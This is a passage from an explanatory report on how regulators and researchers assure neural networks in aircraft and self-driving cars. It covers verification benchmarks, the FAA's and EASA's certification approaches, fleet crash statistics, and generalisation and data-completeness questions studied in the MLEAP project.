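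The neighbourhoods are very small. In the vision transformer benchmark, ε is 1/255, one step on the usual scale of pixel brightness, and the images are only 32 by 32 pixels. Another benchmark, MetaRoom, tests whether a classifier still recognises an indoor object after the camera moves slightly. This is closer to a physical requirement, and the winner settled 99 of its 100 problems. But the camera moves only on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, or rotates a few ten-thousandths of a degree, which is much less than a camera on a moving car shifts between frames.

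If the makers of the pedestrian detector proved local robustness for 1,000 test pictures, the proofs would cover 1,000 tiny regions, and almost any picture the car took on the road would fall outside them. Each proof would strengthen a test result by ruling out hidden failures within the small region around that picture, but the gaps over generalisation and pose would remain.

Broader proofs are possible when a network has a few inputs with physical meanings. An engineer can express "close and directly ahead" as limits on distance and angle, but can't describe a pedestrian that way in pixel values. One ACAS Xu proof can therefore cover a whole class of encounters. A control benchmark called cersyve goes further, with safety properties that cover all the states a system can be in. The winner settled all 12 of the benchmark's problems, but the systems have only two to six state variables and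 the networks have at most about 4,000 parameters.

Verification researchers acknowledge this problem. According to *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), the field concentrates on local robustness because it remains well defined for images and text, where specifying what the network should do is often impractical or impossible. This explanation is the most direct evidence for the techniques-first view, because it means that researchers chose a property they could state over one that a safety case needs.

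Still, researchers had a practical reason to care about local robustness. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) recounts how researchers found that tiny changes to an input could mislead even the most accurate networks. Local robustness rules out exactly that failure. The research began with a real weakness, though one that happened to have a neat mathematical form.

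Making a network easy to verify also lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report that one network trained to be provably robust classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly, and for 66.0% it was both correct and provably robust to changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value. For another such network and changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. A detector that has to reach an accuracy of 0.93 has little room for such losses, though results on small photographs don't transfer directly to a car's camera.

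### Attempts to specify more

One response has been to improve the language in which researchers write properties. The competition's original format, VNN-LIB, suited local robustness but could not, for example, express a relation between two networks. In 2026 its developers released a second version that can express such relations and also handles nonlinear formulas. Every benchmark in that year's main track came with a version in the new format. One problem set that depended on the new format concerns adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The winner settled all 50 problems in this set, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples.

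Researchers have also begun to state properties for object detection, which is closer to what a car needs than classifying a whole picture. For the simplified YOLO network, at least one of the boxes it draws must still identify the same object, with enough confidence, after any small change to the image. The winner proved this in 66 of 72 cases. The pictures are 52 pixels square, and each case still covers only small changes to one picture.

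A richer language doesn't help if nobody can define "pedestrian" in it. The most ambitious solution is to use a second neural network in place of a written description. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains the method. Researchers train a generative model, a network that produces images, to imitate a real kind of variation such as a change in the weather. They then connect it to the network they want to check and verify the two together. The inputs are now the few numbers that control the generative model, so one proof can cover a wide range of realistic images.

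One of the competition's benchmarks does this for pictures of a vehicle ahead. Five numbers control the scene, one for the distance to the vehicle and four for its surroundings. The property to be verified is that a second part of the network recovers the distance within a small margin. The winner settled 20 of the 21 problems, but it proved the property in only 8 and found counterexamples in the other 12. The competition also includes a controller for taxiing aircraft built on the same principle, from a line of work that DARPA's program extended.

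For the pedestrian detector, developers could train a generator to draw people in many poses and then try to prove that the detector finds all of them. Such a proof would come much closer to establishing the claim about pose. But as *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* acknowledges, the guarantee is only as good as the generator. If the generator's training pictures included nobody crouching, it might never draw a crouching person, and the proof would then not cover that pose. The developers would therefore have to show that the generator's training data was complete.

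## The view that evidence comes from use: the FAA's approach and vehicle fleets

According to a third view, usable evidence comes from putting a particular system to a particular use, starting where failures do little harm, and general rules come later. This view is attractive mainly because a car in service will encounter crouching pedestrians and cracked windscreens whether or not its developers thought of them.

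The questions are also narrower for a single application. Nobody can say how much data is enough for machine learning in aviation as a whole, but for a function with a few numerical inputs and a pilot who can ignore its output, an engineer can propose an answer and a regulator can accept or reject it. The FAA has made this case-by-case approach its policy for aircraft. For road vehicles, the same reasoning relies on the crash records of driverless fleets.

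### How the FAA works from applications

The FAA started work on assuring artificial intelligence later than EASA. An advisory committee recommended in 2022 that the agency begin this work. According to Pham (2024), in *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, the agency began planning its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in January 2023 and began writing it in May. The FAA's head of aviation safety signed the roadmap on 23 July 2024.

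The FAA argued there that techniques and uses vary so much that nobody can specify in advance which types of evidence are necessary, and that one guideline for all applications might not be feasible or usable. It preferred to gain experience with individual companies on specific projects. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that Wes Ryan, who certified new technology at the FAA for 20 years, described the choice at a 2025 industry panel as between regulating every possibility up front and "building from concrete examples".

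The FAA limits which systems can serve as early examples. It treats systems that keep learning in flight as a research topic, and it wants companies to start with low-risk functions, or with small drones and experimental aircraft, before moving towards passenger flights.

Existing regulations require equipment to perform its intended function and require its maker to reduce the effects of failures to an acceptable level. These rules apply no matter how the maker produced the software, so the FAA expects them to be adequate for networks with frozen weights. There is not yet an accepted way to show compliance, but companies can seek one through an issue paper. The applicant approaches the FAA early and explains what is new about the design. They then work out criteria for that project and record the means of compliance they agree on. Once the FAA has several issue papers on similar uses, it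 plans to turn them into position papers for each type of use, and eventually into advisory circulars, its general guidance. In 2024 it scheduled the first position papers for early 2026 but set no date for the circulars.

The FAA also lists gaps in its roadmap, and it commissions research there on unexpected behaviour in trained networks, numerical methods of analysis and runtime monitoring, with target dates in 2025 and 2026. In meetings with industry, the agency has also named six characteristics that it wants applicants to turn into requirements and support with evidence. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, these are the model's precision, its behaviour inside and outside the ODD, its expected error, the level of confidence in its output, its sensitivity to disturbed inputs and the completeness of its data. EASA asks about much the same things under generalisation, robustness and completeness.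 The FAA puts more weight on measuring the finished network than on documenting how a company trained it, and it has criticised the draft industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 on the same grounds.

### Recommended Cruise Level

The best-documented test of this approach is a function from Collins Aerospace called Recommended Cruise Level, which suggests efficient altitudes to pilots. A conventional algorithm can make these suggestions but needs a lot of computation, so Collins used a compact neural network. The function is DAL D because a pilot always decides whether to follow its advice. A bad suggestion would most likely waste some fuel.

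Collins chose the function because it was easy. At the panel Evans covered, Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at the company, said that the function was not a new capability and that "the goal was to test the certification path itself".

The company began with a white paper for the FAA. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, list its contents:

- the network's design and intended use, including its ODD
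- the training data, how Collins collected and prepared it, and the training procedure, with the tools and settings used
- test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability and the criteria for the advisory function.

The two sides then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness requirements. The FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q, which applies to several of its technical standard orders (minimum performance standards for types of equipment). The FAA did not relax the level of assurance just because the network was only one part of a larger piece of software.

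Bezzecchi and colleagues do not date the agreement, but the FAA probably approved the issue paper between May 2023 and September 2025. In May 2023, a Collins presentation, *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer 2023), listed "optimal flight level" among possible first applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues described the approved paper at a conference in September 2025. Ford said the work with the FAA took more than a year.

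An issue paper settles how a company may show compliance. Approving equipment that contains the network is a separate decision, and neither Ford nor Bezzecchi and colleagues report such an approval. The method has still advanced further than the ACAS Xu proofs had, because a regulator has agreed to accept it for a real product.

It is less clear that the FAA's approach was faster. Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote that EASA was already applying its concept papers to certification projects and expected its first formal approvals by the end of 2025. The FAA started later and reached its agreement at about the time EASA expected those approvals, but the agreement covered a function chosen for its simplicity.

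### Did earlier research supply the evidence?

Research on verifying neural networks seems to have contributed little to the agreement. Cofer described a level D route in which engineers test the software as a black box against its requirements, with "nothing related to unintended function". Cofer suggested that a neural network might also need a stated ODD, training and verification data sets, and a basic description of its architecture. The white paper's contents closely match that list.

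Elsewhere in the presentation, Cofer described a "toolbox" of research products, including α,β-CROWN and other verifiers, detectors for unfamiliar inputs, and a monitor that hands control to a conventional backup. Cofer assigned formal methods to a different route, meant for small networks that have simple inputs and whose failure could be serious. A company taking that route would have to justify the claim that training had introduced no unintended behaviour.

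Collins knew these tools well. It wrote the 2023 report on formal methods with EASA. Its engineers had also used a verifier called Marabou on a Boeing collision-avoidance network and found a case in which the aircraft failed to turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. They may have run similar checks on the cruise-level network, but Bezzecchi and colleagues do not list any among the evidence.

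The earlier work that best fits the case is a 2022 analysis of DO-178C by Dmitriev and colleagues, one of whom worked at NASA's Ames Research Center. They read the standard as allowing neural networks at level D, and they listed pilot advisory systems among the typical uses. Collins and the FAA reached a similar conclusion in practice, though nothing in Collins's accounts shows that they relied on this analysis.

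### From advice to control

Experience with an altitude adviser is of little help with the functions that companies most want. Jean-Guillaume Durand of Joby Aviation, which develops air taxis, told the same panel that three functions in Joby's autonomy software use machine learning: navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. For these, Durand said, a company must prove that its training data fully represents the weather, lighting and geometry the aircraft will meet. Approval of an altitude adviser does not close this completeness gap. Cofer judged in 2023 that complex networks could not yet meet the objectives for critical functions.

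Researchers funded by the FAA ran into the same limit. A team led by GE Aerospace had developed safety arguments around three "overarching properties": the specification captures what people want, the system meets the specification, and anything else the system does is harmless. The team first tried the arguments on a level D function. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) reports that the minor consequences of a failure and the fairly simple operating conditions limited what the team could learn. The team therefore invented a harder case and assumed that it was DAL A. In this case, networks use images from three cameras to help keep an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown.

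The exercise produced better arguments and example requirements, but it did not involve a product submitted for approval. When the team scored candidate functions, it weighted the maturity of existing verification evidence at zero and commercial interest to the FAA at nine, the top weight. The team was designing the structure of a safety case and left most of the evidence for later.

A broader FAA report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), covers work done between September 2021 and September 2024. It assesses runtime assurance, plans for handling failures in flight, and current verification methods. It concludes that safety-critical uses need significant advances in assurance and certification. It recommends new AI-specific standards and more research, particularly on real-time monitoring and on how people work with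 these systems. The report appeared in June 2026, after the FAA had approved the Collins issue paper, so the published version cannot have guided that agreement.

Supporters of the applications-first approach can reply that nobody proposed to jump from level D to level A. AIA, the trade association for American aerospace manufacturers, also argues that a learned system should not face stricter safety requirements than a conventional one with the same risk. That is a reasonable goal, but it does not provide a way to show that a camera network has met it. In 2024 the FAA estimated that harmonised methods for highly critical systems might be possible in three to five years, given "focused and deliberate research", which implies that experience with simple functions will not be enough.

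### How many miles prove a car safe

The argument applies more directly to cars, because a large fleet's record can show how often its cars crash without anyone explaining how their neural networks work. Whether this is practical depends on how much driving it takes.

Suppose a car has the same small probability *p* of a fatal failure in every mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The probability of driving *n* miles without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is very close to e<sup>−*pn*</sup>. If that probability is 5%, a car with failure rate *p* would have only one chance in 20 of producing such a clean record. An engineer who sees one can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than *p*. Setting e<sup>−*pn*</sup> equal to 1/20 gives

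*n* = ln(20)/*p* ≈ 3/*p*.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), the RAND study behind the figures in Neema's briefing, applied this calculation to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatal failure, which would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. The requirement rises to about 435 million miles with one death and about 580 million with two.

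RAND's larger figures apply to harder statistical tasks. Estimating a fatality rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, which would occur over 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Showing that driverless cars are better than human drivers takes 11 billion miles if their true fatality rate is 20% lower. Over 275 million miles, human drivers would cause three deaths on average and the better cars 2.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Over 11 billion miles, the averages are about 120 and 96, which gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at 95% confidence.

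The estimate of billions of miles therefore depends on counting deaths and assuming a small improvement. Bishop (2016) challenged the first choice in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers. Bishop argued that it makes sense to count crashes instead, because seat belts and airbags will still stop most crashes from becoming fatal when nobody is driving. By RAND's graph, about a million miles would then be enough, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each. But this assumes that driverless cars have the same mix of crashes as human drivers. A car that rarely scraped a bumper but sometimes failed to detect a pedestrian could have a low crash rate and a high death rate.

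### What the fleets have recorded

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has by far the most published data. Its fleet has grown so quickly that studies from two years ago cover only a small fraction of its current mileage.

| Driverless miles | What the study counted | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 million | Crashes reported to the federal regulator | Published crash rates, adjusted for road type, vehicle type and underreporting | 80% for crashes with any reported injury; 55% for police-reported crashes |
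| 25.3 million | Liability insurance claims | All drivers; then only drivers of the newest cars with driver-assistance features | Injury claims 92% and 90%; property damage claims 88% and 86% |
| Over 220 million | Crashes, regardless of fault | Human drivers in the same areas over the same period | 94% for serious or fatal injuries; 82% for any reported injury; 82% for airbag deployment |

The first two rows come from *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), which summarises studies by Kusano and colleagues and by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo. The last row comes from Waymo (2026) and uses data from five areas up to the end of March. With three months' less driving, about 170 million miles in total, Waymo had reported reductions of 92%, 82% and 83% for the same three outcomes, so the results are fairly stable.

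The percentages are based on very different numbers of crashes. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, reports 45 fewer serious crashes and 707 fewer crashes with any injury. This implies that human drivers would have had about 48 serious crashes and that Waymo had about three. Because there were so few, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is wide, from roughly 82% to 99%. For crashes with any injury, Waymo had about 155 against an expected 862, and the interval is 79% to 85%. These intervals account for chance in Waymo's crashes but treat the human benchmark as exact, although it is also uncertain.

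Even the low ends are far above the 20% improvement used to calculate RAND's figure of 11 billion miles. The fleet's record is enough to show that, on the roads where it drives, it has many fewer crashes that injure people than human drivers do. Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, a reduction of 87 crashes. For judging whether its cars detect pedestrians well enough to be safer than human drivers, that figure is more useful than a proof about pixel brightness.

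Waymo produced most of this evidence about its own product, and an outsider cannot easily check how well a benchmark matches the roads its cars used. Quartz (2026) notes in Waymo's favour that the research has passed peer review and that the company reports its crashes to federal safety authorities. Other operators must report crashes too, which makes an independent check possible. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types in driverless operation between 2021 and 2024 across all companies that file these reports. It uses no mileage data, so it cannot give crash rates, but it can test the 56.7-million-mile Waymo study's finding that crashes between vehicles at intersections fell the most. If that finding is right, these crashes should make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, and the comparison suggests they do.

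How Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers remains unresolved. At more than four million miles a week, its fleet will have passed RAND's threshold of 275 million miles in the summer of 2026, but that threshold applies only to a record with no fatal failures, and Waymo's comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. The threshold is also based on the death rate for all American roads, whereas Waymo's comparison with human drivers is limited to surface streets, which leaves out motorways.

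### Risk before proof, and new software after it

The public bears the risk while the evidence accumulates. Since ln(20) is about three, the formula always gives a distance over which a car only as safe as the benchmark would have three failures on average. If the failures being measured are deaths, such a car would kill three people on average during the test. If the robotaxi trips replace human-driven ones, the same number would have died anyway, and the extra harm is only the amount by which the new cars are worse, which nobody knows at the start. A company has no driverless record before its first driverless trip, so it needs evidence from simulation, supervised driving and analysis. Kalra and Paddock reached the same conclusion and called for new testing methods and for regulation that adapts as evidence comes in.

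In aviation, the method can't be used for the most critical functions because it would take too many flight hours. Regulators generally expect an airliner's systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. By the same formula, a company would need three billion hours without a failure to show that a system meets this standard.

Software updates raise another problem, because an old version's record supports a claim about a new version only if the update did not make the software less safe. Waymo's 220 million miles cover many versions of its software. The FAA lets a company use data from service to retrain a network, but requires each new version to go through safety assurance before it flies. Durand called safe updating "the next big question".

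A large fleet can partly address this by collecting new data quickly. The table shows how long a fleet driving four million miles a week would need to show that it matches the human benchmark at 95% confidence, if it started from zero and had no failures. The death rate is RAND's, and the other two rates follow from Waymo's figures.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Failure-free miles needed | Time needed |
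|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.011 | 275 million | 16 months |
| Serious or fatal injury | 0.22 | 14 million | 3–4 weeks |
| Any reported injury | 3.9 | 0.8 million | Less than 2 days |

If an update caused many more injuries, a company could therefore detect the problem within days, though only after some people had been hurt. It could not detect a rise in deaths in time, because it would probably release another version long before the 16 months were up. A small company with 50 cars would also struggle to detect a rise in serious injuries.

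The risk of rare disasters is even harder to estimate, because the formula assumes that each mile is independent. Unlike human drivers, who make their mistakes separately, the cars in a fleet run the same software, so one unusual event, such as a flood or a failed map update, could mislead hundreds of them at once. Millions of ordinary miles provide almost no evidence of how likely that is. Under UL 4600, developers are expected to use performance indicators to watch for warning signs that are more common than crashes, but they have to know which signs predict the disaster.

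A fleet's crash record is also specific to the conditions in which the fleet drove. Quartz reports that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. If the company expanded to a city with heavy snow, its crash rate in Phoenix would not show whether the detector could find a person in a white coat against a snowbank. Crash statistics support the broad claim at the top of a safety case, but they do not support the claims about individual components that a developer needs when conditions change.

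## Whether research answered the questions EASA left open

EASA wants evidence about a learned component before it enters service, when no operating record exists. The agency's records are also unusually good for testing whether naming gaps directs research. They begin with two joint studies with a start-up, followed by a concept paper, a research contract, a second concept paper and proposed rules. Research shaped the early guidance, and EASA later used its guidance to set questions for researchers, who found useful methods but did not settle the hardest questions.

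### Two studies that shaped the guidance

EASA carried out both studies with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up that develops software for autonomous flight. The first ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used a camera-based landing aid as its example. The second ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and used a camera system that detects other aircraft. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the latest edition of the second study's report, describes both projects.

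The first study focused on generalisation and data quality, and largely left out the computers that would run the network. The second covered those computers, as well as detecting unfamiliar inputs, estimating uncertainty and explaining a network's outputs.

The results reached the guidance quickly because some of the same people worked on both. Six of the second report's 13 authors worked for EASA, and one of them, Guillaume Soudain, is the named author of the agency's 2021 and 2024 concept papers. EASA opened a draft of the first paper for comment in April 2021, while the second study was still running, and Cima and colleagues write that each activity benefited from the other. The first study's main product, a W-shaped development process, became the core of EASA's guidance.

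This is strong evidence that research changed a framework, but no published list of gaps prompted the research. The first study began seven months before EASA published its first roadmap on artificial intelligence. Daedalean wanted to sell camera-based avionics and EASA needed to know how to assess them, so the research started from a particular kind of product. Daedalean also had a commercial interest in a process that its own products could pass. Cima and colleagues describe the findings of a white paper from DEEL, a separate certification workgroup, as compatible with their own, which is some reassurance.

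EASA did not adopt everything the studies offered. Cima and colleagues expected the agency to add the aircraft-detection system to the examples in its updated guidance, but the examples listed in the 2024 paper include the landing aid and not the aircraft-detection system.

### The W-shaped process

The W adds a second V to the usual V-shaped process because developers build a learned component twice: once when they train the network, and again when they convert it to run on an aircraft's computer. For the landing aid, the steps might go as follows:

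1. Requirements management: engineers decide how accurately the component must locate the runway, from what distances and in what weather.
2. Data management: they collect and label pictures of runways, and divide them into separate sets for training, validation and testing.
3. Learning process management: they choose which network designs to try, how to measure performance and which tools to train with.
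4. Model training: they train several networks, compare them on the validation set and select one.
5. Learning process verification: they run the selected network on the test set, estimate how well the result will carry over to new pictures and study the failures.
6. Model implementation: they convert the network for the aircraft's computer.
7. Inference model verification and integration: they check that the converted network is still accurate, runs fast enough and fits in memory. ("Inference" means running a trained network.)
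8. Independent data and learning verification: they confirm that the team used the data correctly and that the data met its requirements.
9. Requirements verification: they test the component against the requirements they started with.

On the diagram, the path goes down from requirements to training, up to verification of the trained network, down again to implementation, and up to the final checks.

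The conversion can change the network's answers. To save memory, for example, developers often replace 32-bit weights with 8-bit ones, which can take only 256 different values. Each rounding error is small, but the errors pass through every layer and can change the answer for a borderline picture from "runway" to "no runway". A guarantee about the trained network may therefore not apply to the one on the aircraft. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA requires applicants to document every such transformation and show that it does not degrade the network's behaviour.

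This part of the problem turned out to be tractable, because a developer can run both versions of the network on the same pictures and compare the outputs, although that does not cover pictures outside the set. The W-shaped process is less helpful for verifying the trained network. It sets out when to estimate generalisation and robustness, but not which method would give an estimate that EASA could accept.

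### How the open questions reached MLEAP

EASA's guidance consists of numbered objectives, most of them with an anticipated means of compliance. In EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the 2024 concept paper, the agency expected the MLEAP project to help complete the means of compliance. The affected objectives include these four:

| Objective | What the applicant has to do |
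|---|---|
| LM-04 | Give quantified bounds on how well the network generalises |
| LM-13 | Verify that the trained network is robust in adverse conditions |
| LM-14 | Check the generalisation bounds against the test data |
| IMP-10 | Verify robustness again for the network that will run on the aircraft |

MLEAP also worked on the data management objectives. Bezzecchi and colleagues point to two of these, DM-07 and DM-08, under which applicants define requirements for the completeness, accuracy and labelling of their data and verify that the data meet them.

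The project ran from 3 May 2022 to 2 May 2024 with a budget of €1,457,400. Airbus Protect, a safety consultancy within the Airbus group, led it. Its partners were LNE, the French national laboratory for measurement and testing, and Numalis, which makes tools for analysing neural networks. According to EASA's leaflet, the project was to focus on systems that support human decisions or work in a team with people. In the medium term, it was supposed to ease some of the limits on machine learning in safety-critical applications.

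The first Daedalean study helps explain where MLEAP's questions came from. It had covered generalisation and data quality by March 2020, more than two years before MLEAP began. MLEAP's final report also contains an updated version of the study's table classifying methods for calculating generalisation bounds. This overlap, together with a contract tied to the objectives, makes the evidence that named gaps directed the project about as strong as such evidence gets.

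EASA's influence was on applied work, however. Mathematicians had been studying generalisation bounds since the 1970s, and companies already sold tools for checking data sets. MLEAP's purpose was to find out which existing methods could support an application for approval.

### What a generalisation bound promises

If a network gets 2% of its training pictures wrong, its error rate on new pictures will probably be higher, because training adjusted the weights to fit the training pictures. The difference between the two error rates is the generalisation gap, and a bound is a limit the gap is unlikely to exceed.

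EASA's 2024 paper includes a classical bound from statistical learning theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is no larger than

√((*d* ln(2*n*/*d*) + ln(1/δ)) / *n*).

*n* is the number of training samples, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, *d*, measures how flexible a type of model is. It is the largest number of inputs that the model could sort into two classes in every possible way, given the right weights. A straight line on a sheet of paper can divide three well-placed points in all eight ways, but it cannot do this for any set of four points, so its *d* is 3. A very flexible model can fit almost any set of labels, including random ones, so its success on the training data is weak evidence that it has learned anything general.

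Take *d* = 10,000, a million training samples and δ = 0.05:

- 2*n*/*d* is 200, and its natural logarithm is about 5.3.
- Multiplying by *d* gives about 53,000. The term for confidence, ln(20), adds only 3.
- Dividing by a million gives 0.053, and the square root is about 0.23.

A developer could conclude only that a network with a 2% error rate in training will probably have an error rate of no more than 25% on new pictures. Reducing that gap from 0.23 to 0.01 would take about 1.2 billion labelled samples. A common textbook version of the formula has slightly larger constants and gives a gap of 0.25 instead of 0.23.

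A *d* of 10,000 is also modest. A network's *d* tends to grow with its number of adjustable values. Each of the small ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks has about 13,000 of these, while networks that interpret images often have millions. If *d* were 10 million, even 100 million samples would give a bound of 0.55. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question has an error rate of 0.5, so the bound would be useless to an assessor.

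In practice, large networks usually generalise far better than the formula suggests, because the formula has to hold for every set of weights that training might have produced and for every possible distribution of data. Its estimates are therefore too pessimistic to distinguish a good network from a bad one.

Researchers have tried to tighten such bounds by replacing *d* with properties of the particular network, such as the overall size of its weights. According to the final report, misunderstanding these bounds is a common pitfall in developing a network, and some measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation. A developer who chose the network with the best value on one of those measures could therefore pick the one that does worse on new pictures.

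### Testing one network instead

A developer can get a much better figure by leaving the training data aside and testing the finished network on pictures it has never seen. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives the number of test samples needed. For a true error rate that exceeds the measured one by no more than ε, with confidence 1 − δ, the requirement is

*n* = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²).

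With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 3.0 divided by 0.0002, or about 15,000 samples. The classical bound requires roughly 80,000 times as many for the same margin. The size of the network doesn't appear in the formula because the developer fixed the weights before looking at the test set, so the bound only has to cover one network. If the pedestrian detector from the AMLAS example scored 0.94 on 15,000 suitable pictures, its makers could claim an accuracy of at least 0.93 with 95% confidence.

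Cima and colleagues warn that evaluating several models on the test set can invalidate the guarantee unless developers control it carefully. A developer who tests 100 networks and keeps the best will probably choose one that scored well partly by luck. To allow for this, the developer can divide δ by 100, which raises the requirement to about 38,000 samples. This is feasible, provided the developer has kept count of the networks tested.

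Testing one network comes close to what LM-14 requires. LM-04 could add a bound calculated from the design, which could help a developer decide how much data to collect before training starts and would not depend on keeping the test set secret. Both advantages would be useful if the bound were tight. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a typical response to LM-04 as a mixture of extensive testing and theoretical analysis, but for any large network, nearly all of the evidence has to come from the tests.

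Both formulas assume that the samples are independent and come from the same distribution as the images the component will process in service. Both conditions are hard to meet. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 15,000 frames in a little over eight minutes, but consecutive frames are almost identical, so the frames from one approach to a runway may be statistically closer to one sample than to thousands.

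The distribution can be wrong even when the samples are independent. Suppose the landing aid is right on 98% of clear pictures and 80% of foggy ones. If 2% of the test pictures are foggy, it scores 97.6% overall. At an airport where 20% of approaches are in fog, its accuracy is 94.4%. The drop is more than three times the margin of 0.01, and collecting more test pictures in the same proportions would not reveal it.

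The number of samples is therefore easier to get right than how well they represent the ODD. A good test result supports the safety claim only if the test data is representative, and representativeness was the subject of MLEAP's first task.

### What MLEAP learned about data

MLEAP had three tasks, on the completeness and representativeness of data, on generalisation, and on robustness. The team drew its models and data from Airbus's internal projects and from open sources, and chose three use cases:

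| Use case | Data | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing air traffic controllers' spoken instructions | Recordings in several accents, including French and Chinese | At most 10% of words wrong |
| Finding dents and lightning damage on aircraft in service | Photographs | 95% accuracy |
| Replacing the ACAS Xu tables with a neural network | Tables of numbers | Complete agreement with the tables |

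These are realistic uses, but the targets fall short of safety requirements. At a word error rate of 10%, a ten-word instruction has one mistake on average. The mistake may be harmless, but it matters a great deal if the wrong word is a digit in an altitude. The 95% target for damage does not specify which 5% the system may get wrong, although the tool is meant to assist inspectors, not replace them.

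For the data task, the team identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative, including the definition of the ODD, the way the developers work and other qualities of the data. The team then reviewed more than 80 references and chose methods, which it tested first on small practice data sets, then on larger ones resembling the use cases, and finally on the use cases themselves. Testing in stages helped the researchers tell whether a disappointing result came from the method or from unfamiliar data.

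None of the methods could isolate even a subset of the factors. According to the executive summary of MLEAP's report, this was because most tools were not designed to measure completeness or representativeness directly. Their results were "fuzzy" and needed rigorous expert analysis. The team got usable results on tables and images, but its experiments on numerical representations of speech "did not yield helpful results". It dismissed few methods and called the overall results encouraging, but concluded that no single tool was enough for any particular problem.

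Completeness is hard to reduce to one number. Suppose an ODD has ten parameters, such as light, weather and runway surface, each with five possible values. A developer might require the data to include every pair of values, such as dusk with rain or snow with a short runway. There are 1,125 such pairs, and fewer than 100 well-chosen pictures can cover them all. That data set would be complete by this measure, but it would include only about 0.001% of the almost ten million possible combinations of all ten parameters. To decide which measure matters, the developer needs to know which conditions interact to cause failures, and may learn that only after training the network.

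To account for this, MLEAP recommends that developers use the ODD to decide in advance what data to collect, then use the trained network's behaviour to improve the data set. If the landing aid does badly at dusk, for example, they would collect more pictures taken at dusk. This is sensible, and it gives an assessor a process to examine. But the network's errors can reveal weaknesses only on pictures that somebody has collected, so they will not show that the data set lacks pictures of a runway during a volcanic ash fall.

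EASA had asked how an applicant could show that a data set was complete. The project produced a structured way to investigate the question and first-hand knowledge of which tools help. An applicant still has to choose a threshold and persuade EASA that it is high enough.

### Generalisation and robustness in the project

The generalisation task reviewed bounds and also produced practical advice. The final report warns against unsuitable training objectives, performance measures and data splits, and against models that are too simple or too complex for the problem. Video data is easy to split badly. If a developer assigns individual frames at random, near-identical pictures from the same approach will end up in both the training and test sets, and the network will seem to generalise when it has only memorised the runway. Keeping all frames from a flight in the same set avoids this.

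Such advice can make a test result more trustworthy, but EASA had asked for a quantified guarantee. More than a year after MLEAP ended, Bezzecchi and colleagues still cited it as a project that had investigated practical ways to meet LM-04, not as the source of a settled method. They also described formal methods, runtime monitors and automated test generation as possible means of compliance that people were still exploring.

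Robustness posed a different difficulty because EASA uses the term broadly, to cover rare conditions inside the ODD, inputs outside it and deliberate attacks. International standards draw the boundaries differently. The MLEAP team distinguished image disturbances at the level of pixels, the domain, objects, scenes and whole scenarios. For a landing aid, sensor noise changes pixels, a truck on the runway adds an object, and a low sun that brightens throughout the approach is a scenario.

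Proof is available mainly at the level of pixels, where it can support LM-13 only for small changes to individual pictures. Most of an ODD's important variation is in objects and scenarios, and there developers usually have to rely on tests, because nobody can list every picture that counts as "a truck on the runway".

The second Daedalean study had suggested another safeguard, checking that inputs fit the expected distribution, which Cima and colleagues regard as a prerequisite for guaranteeing performance on new data. A runtime monitor could do this by comparing each picture with the data used in development, but it would inherit any weakness in that data. If the data includes too few pictures of fog, the monitor may reject safe pictures taken in fog, or accept pictures of a kind on which there is little record of the landing aid's performance.

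### What reached the proposed rules

The order of publication limited what MLEAP could contribute to EASA's rules. EASA issued its second concept paper in March 2024, but MLEAP's final report is dated 28 May 2024, so the concept paper could draw only on the project's interim results. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, state that the rulemaking will be based on that concept paper. EASA could still add later findings to the rules.

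EASA described the problem in much the same way in both concept papers. The introductions use the same words for the challenge of making data correct, complete and representative. On robustness, EASA wrote of "elaborating pertinent guarantees" in 2021 and "ensuring robustness" in 2024. It gave no reason for dropping "guarantees", and it kept the demand for quantified bounds. The guidance on learning assurance grew from about 22 pages to 38, but the page counts don't show how much of the addition came from MLEAP.

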